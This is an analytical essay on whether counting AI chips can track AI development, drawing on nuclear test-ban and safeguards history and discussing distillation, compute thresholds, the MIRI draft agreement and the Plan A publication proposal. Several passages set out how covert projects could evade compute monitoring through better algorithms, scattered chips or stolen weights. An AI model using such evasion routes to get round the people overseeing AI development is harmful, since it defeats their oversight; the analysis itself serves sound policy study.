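In September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said in a joint advisory that Chinese developers had been extracting abilities from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, none of which immediately responded to the Associated Press (*China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, ABC News, 2026). China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded. Its commerce ministry said that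 distillation was a common and neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). On September 30 OpenAI separately accused Moonshot of distilling models (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

Some unauthorized distillation probably took place, since several companies and agencies have made similar claims and the Chinese replies have partly defended the practice. It is much less clear how much it helped. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure the role of distillation in China's AI industry as a whole. The accusers also have an interest in believing it helped a lot, because that would be a flattering explanation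 of how competitors with fewer chips have kept so close.

#### How much compute distillation can replace

If we assume that each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, the three developers collected about 32 billion tokens in total. Under Nesov's revised assumptions, Anthropic trained the first version of Opus 4 on about 27 trillion tokens. The exchanges would be about 0.1 percent of that. They could have been very valuable in the later stages of training, where developers use less data and quality matters more, but they could not have replaced pretraining, for which the three developers still needed chips.

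A White House official alleged that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips as well as distillation for Kimi K3, according to Stan (2026), in *White House*, though Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. Even if the whole allegation is true, distillation did not remove Moonshot's need for advanced chips.

Distillation can lead outsiders to overestimate a developer's skill. Suppose a rival uses 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match a model that would normally take 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If this more than threefold saving came from distillation, the rival can repeat it only while someone else has a better model to learn from. Its high conversion factor would apply to catching up and might disappear if it tried to take the lead, or if American companies blocked its access to their models.

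A developer can use distillation to catch up and then improve the result with its own research. So the stronger claim by the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that Chinese companies can "never get ahead" because they distill American models, doesn't follow. And a government that worries about a particular danger, such as AI that can break into computer networks, may not care who is ahead. On the day of OpenAI's accusation, Ruberry also reported a warning from Anthropic that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivaled Claude Mythos in hacking ability.

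### Whether AI training also depends on tacit knowledge

If weapon designers can't write down everything they know, the same may be true of people who train AI models. A published paper usually describes what worked and leaves out most of what didn't. Paino's account of GPT-4.5 suggests that many methods that succeed in small tests fail in large ones, and someone who has seen those failures will waste less chip time. If gw is right that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, even the company that trained GPT-4 could not just repeat its own method with more chips.

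But an AI method exists mostly as code, which is explicit knowledge. If an engineer takes the training software to another company with similar chips, it will do the same calculations there. AI engineers can also find mistakes faster than weapon designers. They can monitor the loss throughout a training run and start again from a saved copy, whereas Livermore's designers had to wait for a test. So lacking tacit knowledge probably delays a copier less in AI than in a nuclear program.

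Two cases give a rough idea of how quickly AI developers can match a rival's methods. DeepSeek published its reasoning model four months after OpenAI released its first. DeepSeek may have had some help, since American agencies date Chinese distillation to at least late 2024, but four months is quick even with help. On nostalgebraist's reading, Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning about a year after OpenAI.

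If the best methods become *g* times as efficient each year, a developer that lags behind them has a disadvantage of

gap in efficiency = *g*^(lag in years)

If methods become 2.8 times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues found, the leader's methods are 1.4 times as efficient as those of a program four months behind, and 2.8 times as efficient as those of a program a year behind. At the Epoch AI author's best guess of 10 times a year, the leader's advantage is 2.2 times for a four-month lag and 10 times for a one-year lag. A delay that would hardly matter in a nuclear program can therefore make a chip count seriously misleading in AI.

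AI systems may also be taking over some of the skill involved in AI research. METR tentatively attributed most of the current speed-up at Anthropic to help from AI. If the company's models have learned to do part of its research, someone who stole their weights would also get part of the ability to improve them, unlike someone who stole a warhead.

MacKenzie and Spinardi's hope that people might forget how to build the bomb applies only partly to AI. Engineers who train large models could lose their skills if they stopped, as weapon designers could, but an open-weight model will still run on any suitable computer after everyone who trained it has retired.

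### What copying does to a chip count

Suppose a dangerous system takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train with today's methods, which would take about 32,000 of the example chips 90 days. Three developers have 40,000, 20,000 and 12,000 chips. The developer with 20,000 chips discovers a method that makes training three times as efficient. The table shows how many chips each developer would need to do the same work with the old methods.

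| Chips owned | Old methods everywhere | Middle developer has a secret method | Everyone has the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 120,000 |
| 20,000 | 20,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| 12,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 | 36,000 |

While the method is secret, the middle developer has the most effective compute, so an outsider who ranks the three developers by their chips puts the wrong one first. Once everyone has the method, chips convert to effective compute at the same rate for all three, and the ranking by chips is correct again.

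As the method spreads, more developers can also build the dangerous system. At first, only the largest of the three had the 32,000 chips required. The new method lowers the requirement to about 10,700, which all three have. A government's chip count then becomes more useful for judging who is ahead, but to know who could be dangerous, the government has to start watching much smaller developers, who are more numerous and easier to overlook.

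Outsiders can adjust faster if the middle developer publishes the method, because they can then test it and work out the new requirement themselves. If one rival steals it instead, two developers have the method and outsiders may not know that either does. The ranking becomes accurate again only if copiers can use the method as well as its inventor, and a lack of tacit knowledge may prevent that for a time.

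In a nuclear program, a widely copied design would also make material per warhead more similar between states and let smaller stocks matter.

Anyone who copies a trained model's weights needs only enough chips to run the model, not to train it. A model with 400 billion weights, for example, needs five H100s per copy. If the smallest developer stole a dangerous system that the largest had trained, a chip count would show only how many copies each could run, up to 8,000 at the largest and 2,400 at the smallest.

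## How monitors allow for progress they cannot see

Outsiders seldom know how good a nuclear rival's designers are, so governments have set limits on material as if every builder were competent, banned the tests that designers learn from, kept design information secret, and accepted some uncertainty. People who want to monitor AI through its chips have proposed a version of each, although one group would publish the algorithms instead of hiding them.

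### Compute thresholds as a safety margin

If a significant quantity of plutonium goes missing, the IAEA assumes that the state's physicists might be able to make a bomb from it. Specialists dispute how many kilograms should count as significant, but the assumption means inspectors don't have to judge each state's skill.

A compute threshold applies the same idea to AI. A developer that uses more than a set amount of training compute takes on extra legal duties, whatever its methods. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California counts reinforcement learning and other later training toward the total, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by moving compute out of pretraining.

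A fixed line covers less and less as methods improve. If they become *g* times as efficient each year,

compute needed later = compute needed today ÷ *g*^(years elapsed)

If the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls threefold each year, close to the rate Ho and colleagues found, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in about two years. If it falls tenfold each year, the same drop would take one year. McCandlish's statement about the 2026 Claude models suggests that some frontier models are already below the American threshold.

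Both American laws also apply their main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A small company with very efficient methods could therefore escape those duties even if lawmakers lowered the compute threshold.

Lawmakers expected the thresholds to need changing. The EU act lets the European Commission amend its threshold for reasons that include algorithmic improvements. California's technology department has to review the state's definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes. A threshold meant to single out the leading developers should rise as they build bigger data centers, but one meant to catch every model above a fixed level of danger has to fall.

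As the line falls, it eventually reaches clusters of chips that are hard to find. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate how hard in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. The table combines their estimates with the earlier example, in which 32,000 chips take 90 days to train a dangerous system.

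| Chips needed for a 90-day run | Difficulty of finding them | Years until then at 3× a year | Years until then at 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 100 | Possibly quite difficult | 5.3 | 2.5 |

These times are too short if the best new methods help large runs more than small ones, and too long if a developer will accept a slower run. A run that lasts a year needs only a quarter as many chips as one that does the same computation in three months.

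Scher and colleagues try to leave a margin for unseen progress in their draft agreement, which would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require inspectors' approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art when they wrote, and a hundredth of the American legal threshold. Training methods would offset a hundredfold margin in about four years if their efficiency tripled each year, or in two years if it grew tenfold each year. The head of the agreement's technical body could lower the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China approved it.

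The draft also requires owners to put any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. By the draft's calculation, they could perform 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to perform 10²⁴.

The IAEA has been able to keep the same significant quantities for decades because every fission weapon needs some minimum amount of fissile material, however skilled its designer. Nobody knows of a similar minimum for compute, so a margin that looks large today may be too small in a few years.

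### The ban on nuclear tests

A test ban limits design progress more directly. Monitors don't have to see a rival's designs if they can stop the rival from finding out which ones work. South Africa built six simple weapons without a confirmed test, but designers of more advanced warheads relied heavily on testing. In April 1963 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that the United States could keep its superiority in nuclear weapons technology only with an energetic test program (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003).

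Nuclear tests in the open air are easy to detect, but the shaking from an underground test can be mistaken for an earthquake. In 1958 experts from both Cold War blocs concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons. New American data then suggested that underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. This suggestion turned out to be wrong, but only after it had made the negotiations harder.

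The United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. In the early 1960s American officials usually asked for 20 visits a year, enough to check a fifth of the events in the Soviet Union that instruments couldn't identify. That implies about 100 such events a year. If the Soviet Union had hidden *k* tests among them and inspectors had picked *n* events at random, their chance of visiting at least one test would have been

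chance ≈ 1 − (1 − *n*/100)^*k*

With ten hidden tests, the chance of catching at least one is 26 percent with three inspections, 52 percent with seven and 89 percent with twenty. With a single hidden test, the chance is only 3, 7 and 20 percent. Real inspectors would have done better than these figures by going to the most suspicious sites first, but neither government could have used a formula to decide what chance was good enough.

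The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, usually offered three inspections a year and regarded any more than that as spying. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a State Department account of the talks, describes a misunderstanding that made matters worse. Late in 1962 the American negotiator Arthur Dean had two informal conversations with Soviet officials without an interpreter. The officials came away believing that he would accept two to four inspections, but Dean said he had mentioned eight to ten.

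In January 1963 the two sides met ten times. The Soviet negotiators provided a list of 73 seismic stations, and both sides exchanged data on background noise at possible monitoring sites, according to the Office of the Historian's *258. Editorial Note*. They still could not agree on the number of inspections. Within a few weeks the United States lowered its demand to ten a year and then to seven, as The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported that March. Kennedy was privately willing to consider six or even five. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the Soviet figure of three and the American figure of seven as political judgments about how much uncertainty each government should accept, and notes that neither came from a technical expert.

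In July Khrushchev withdrew the offer and said he would allow no inspections. In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where monitors could detect them without inspectors. Underground tests remained legal, and that month American officials began preparing a series of larger ones. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty helped the superpowers develop weapons, because underground testing became routine. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to stop the design progress that monitors couldn't see.

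### Whether a training run is like a test

AI developers learn from large training runs which methods work at full scale, much as weapon designers learned from nuclear tests. A ban on large runs could therefore slow algorithmic progress as well as prevent the largest models.

But a training run is much harder to detect than an underground nuclear explosion, which sends a signal through the earth to other countries within minutes. A training run sends no such signal, and from outside, the data center may look much the same as when it is answering customers' questions. Scher and colleagues note that, with 2025 methods, training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running one does. Inspectors could therefore require a site to use slow cables that make training impractical, although this depends on their getting inside and on methods not changing.

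Late detection is also a bigger problem with AI. A state that carries out one forbidden nuclear test has gained knowledge but still has to build warheads, whereas a developer that completes one forbidden training run has a finished model and can start copying it. Monitors would therefore have to detect the run while it was still going on, or learn of it before it started.

A limit on one kind of training could also push developers toward another, much as the 1963 treaty pushed tests underground. To prevent this, the MIRI draft counts pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning alike. It also sets a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for further training of existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone could download the weights of many of them. Neither threshold covers the extra compute that a reasoning model can use on each answer.

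Daley considers a less ambitious arrangement between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare any training run above a set amount of compute before it began, and undeclared runs of that size would be illegal. Laboratories, cloud companies and owners of large clusters would keep records that they couldn't alter without leaving traces. A joint office would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access if it found discrepancies. Both countries could keep developing AI, with less reason to fear a surprise.

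This is more like verifying a test ban than chip counting alone is, because it concerns events. But as with every compute threshold, nobody has to declare a dangerous run if better methods bring it below the threshold.

### Limits on research

Scher and colleagues don't believe that any threshold can keep up with algorithmic progress for long, so their draft would also restrict research. They argue that if algorithms improved threefold each year, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and only a draconian system could monitor them. A sudden discovery would be worse because monitors might have little warning. Scher and colleagues use Ho and colleagues' estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of progress at once. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the transformer's benefit grew to a factor of hundreds at larger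 scales, a similar discovery today could help a large hidden project by much more than a factor of 7.2 and a tiny one by much less.

The draft covers improvements that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers ways of training across many small sites, types of AI that don't depend on machine learning, and better AI chips. An international office would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must ban. Scientists could still use AI for drug discovery, climate modeling and other specific uses.

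One part of this would give inspectors direct evidence about hidden progress. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP could use only methods on an approved list, and inspectors would examine the code. Finding an unfamiliar method would give them good reason to suspect forbidden research. This would work only for runs that developers declare, but counting chips provides no comparable evidence.

For everything else, governments would have to keep track of people. The draft estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences. Officials would interview researchers, follow where they worked and place auditors in some organizations. The draft's more encouraging precedent is a center set up in 1994 that gave former Soviet weapon scientists peaceful work, so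 they had less reason to sell their skills. But a researcher with a new idea and 16 chips could still test it on a small scale without anyone's permission. Governments would have a better chance of stopping the large experiments that show whether the idea works at scale.

#### Nuclear secrecy law

The United States has restricted scientific ideas before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 treats all information about making nuclear weapons or fissile material as secret unless the government decides to release it. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because nobody has to classify it, and even a private citizen can create it by accident. The 1946 act allowed the death penalty for sharing it with treasonous intent.

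Courts have never settled whether the government can constitutionally ban the publication of nuclear weapons information. In 1979 the government sued *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish what it called the secret of the hydrogen bomb. Officials dropped the case as moot after a newspaper printed similar information, so the Supreme Court never ruled on the question.

Secrecy law also differs from the MIRI draft's proposal in that it restricts only who may learn about weapon design. American laboratories kept improving their weapons under it, and yield for a given weight rose more than a thousandfold in 15 years. The law made that progress harder for others to copy and for outsiders to see. A similar law for AI might slow the spread of a new method but make a rival's conversion factor harder to estimate. Only a ban on the research itself would slow the progress, and no country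 with a serious nuclear weapons program seems to have accepted one.

#### Whether international safeguards held back weapons research

There is little evidence that the IAEA greatly slowed research into cheaper and better nuclear weapons, though some supporters of AI limits argue that it did and that an AI agency could do the same for algorithms. IAEA inspectors look for diverted nuclear material and have no general power to examine a country's physics research.

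The dates don't fit well either. American designers had made most of their gains by the early 1960s, before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed, and progress then leveled off for other reasons. Iran did its coordinated work on a nuclear device before the end of 2003, while its declared material was under safeguards. Scientists have openly studied laser enrichment of uranium since the 1970s, although a cheap method would make nuclear weapons much harder to control.

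Safeguards probably did discourage weapon design indirectly. A government that can't get fissile material has little reason to pay for design work, and the treaty's ban on making weapons discouraged others from trying. But a shortage of chips may encourage research on algorithms. A company with too few chips can still make money from better algorithms, and it has more reason than better-supplied competitors to look for ways to use less compute.

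### Publishing the algorithms

*AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, recommends a plan called Plan A. The United States and China would agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, monitor nearly all large clusters and make AI research public. Dozens of companies could then catch up with the leaders. Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ryan Greenblatt and their co-authors don't claim that governments are likely to adopt the plan.

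The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* proposes that researchers publish nearly all algorithms, code and documentation, while model weights and some training data stay inside the data centers. Data could leave the research sites only through channels limited to about one megabyte a second, so sending out a model with 400 billion one-byte weights would take almost five days. This limit would slow a theft but not stop it on its own. Everything sent out would also go into a public database, where people might notice the theft.

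Publishing new algorithms would solve much of the monitor's problem, since outsiders could test them and chip counts would rank developers much more accurately. Companies would also have less reason to race to develop them, since competitors would get them immediately.

The obvious drawback is that hidden projects would get them too. The plan accepts this partly because secrecy, in its view, probably would not work. By its rough estimate, 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak under full publication, compared with 47 percent if researchers worked behind a guarded boundary but could go home, and 14 percent if nobody could leave the data center or send information out. It treats governments making poor rules in secret as a greater worry than covert projects.

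Plan A therefore depends on finding the chips. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the proposal, reports an estimate that governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, which they would move to licensed sites open to the other country's auditors. Of the 15 million H100-equivalents in the world in January 2026, the remaining 1.5 percent would be 225,000, about seven times the 32,000 that could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. Scattered chips are much less useful than a single cluster, but some owners could bring theirs together.

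#### The objection from low training compute

On December 5, 2026, backslashN argued on LessWrong that Anthropic's disclosures about its models the day before undermined Plan A. If 10²⁶ FLOP is enough for a frontier model, clusters outside the monitoring system may soon be, or may already be, large enough to use the published algorithms dangerously. Another user replied that covert projects now looked easier than Plan A assumed, so the pause could not last as long. The same user suggested that algorithmic advances might also be easier than people had thought, and Plan A would force developers to share each one.

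The objection is partly right, but the plan never assumed that a hidden project could not carry out one large training run. One branch of the scenario gives such a project about 500,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about six days at the rates used above. A comment on *Additional Research for Plan A* mentions a median estimate of 1.5 million.

The authors expect a covert project to fall behind because it would have few chips for research. In the same branch, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents, and about half of them are used for AI research. That is 200 times as many as the covert project has. Greenblatt's formula for software progress, which gives research compute an exponent of 0.45, implies that with equal research labor, the project would improve its methods about 11 times more slowly than everyone else.

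Publication would remove much of the handicap that slows covert projects, because they could use other people's results instead of making their own discoveries. Each published improvement would also lower the compute requirement, letting the hidden chips do more.

The *Transparency Plan* acknowledges the problem. Its main safeguard against leaks is to have the United States and China limit the pace of algorithm research, so that developers don't invent many new algorithms. So Plan A and the MIRI draft disagree about secrecy, but both call on governments to restrain this research. If governments can do that, a low training requirement today shortens the pause but doesn't defeat the plan. Otherwise, publication could quite quickly make it possible to build dangerous systems with unmonitored chips.

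Larsen and Dean, who helped write Plan A, have since proposed a smaller step in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). They want AI companies to disclose what they use their compute for and independent auditors to check the figures. In their illustrative disclosure, a company spends 64 percent of its compute on research to make its models more capable and 19 percent on serving customers. Governments could then limit the research share without counting chips again. By their rough estimate, capping it at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay runaway AI self-improvement by about a year. They don't think that would be enough, and want governments to use the year to prepare something more durable.

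### How much doubt to accept

Closer inspection could reduce the doubt in all these schemes, but states have reasons to refuse it even when they intend to comply. Daley takes this point from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that reassures one state can also reveal the other's weaknesses, which the first could exploit in a later crisis. Khrushchev, for example, wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position."

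This conflict is worse for AI because inspectors may need to verify the very information a developer wants to keep secret. Inspectors under New START could count warheads through a cover that hid how they were made. But inspectors can't check that a training run uses only approved methods without learning what the methods are. Under the MIRI draft, developers would report all the training code and data for monitored runs to the international technical body, and American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve each run. A developer with a method three times as efficient as its rival's might lose that advantage in a single inspection.

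Chips that can prove how they were used without revealing the details would help, but Daley warns that other technical advances may not. Better AI tools would help inspectors spot violations, but inspectors could also use them to infer military or commercial secrets from the same records. Developers would then want to hide more, and the remaining uncertainty would give domestic opponents of the agreement a reason to demand even more access. Plan A would ease part of this conflict, since inspectors can't steal a method that is already public, but weights, data and military uses would remain secret.

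Refusing access also has drawbacks. Panda and McKeon argue that governments find it hard to ignore worst cases when a technology could do great harm, and that good verification helps them avoid planning for those cases. American planners never entirely stopped fearing a Soviet first strike. Unlike the size of a plutonium stock, which limits fission yield, a count of chips sets no limit on what a rival's algorithms could achieve. A government that thinks a rival's algorithms could be ten times better than its own may prepare as though the rival had ten times as many chips, and the rival may do the same.

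In the test ban debate, some American officials accepted imperfect verification. Christian Herter, Eisenhower's secretary of state, would settle for a system that discouraged cheating without catching every case, while conservative senators wanted one without gaps. Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, saw some risk in the proposed treaty but thought the country would be in more danger without it. McNamara was right to compare the treaty with having no treaty, because a government is usually even less certain about its rival without an agreement.

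Daley's proposal doesn't guarantee that both sides will want an agreement. He points out that some nuclear treaties rested on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability. A country that expects a lead in AI to become permanent would lose by giving its rival advance warning, so the proposal makes sense only if neither side is confident of such a lead.

Any uncertainty the two governments accepted would also grow as AI methods improved. If they agreed today to tolerate 10,000 unmonitored AI chips, and methods improved threefold a year, then two years from now those chips could do what would take 90,000 today. By contrast, if they had settled on seven inspections in 1963, the chance of catching a hidden nuclear test would probably have been about the same two years later.
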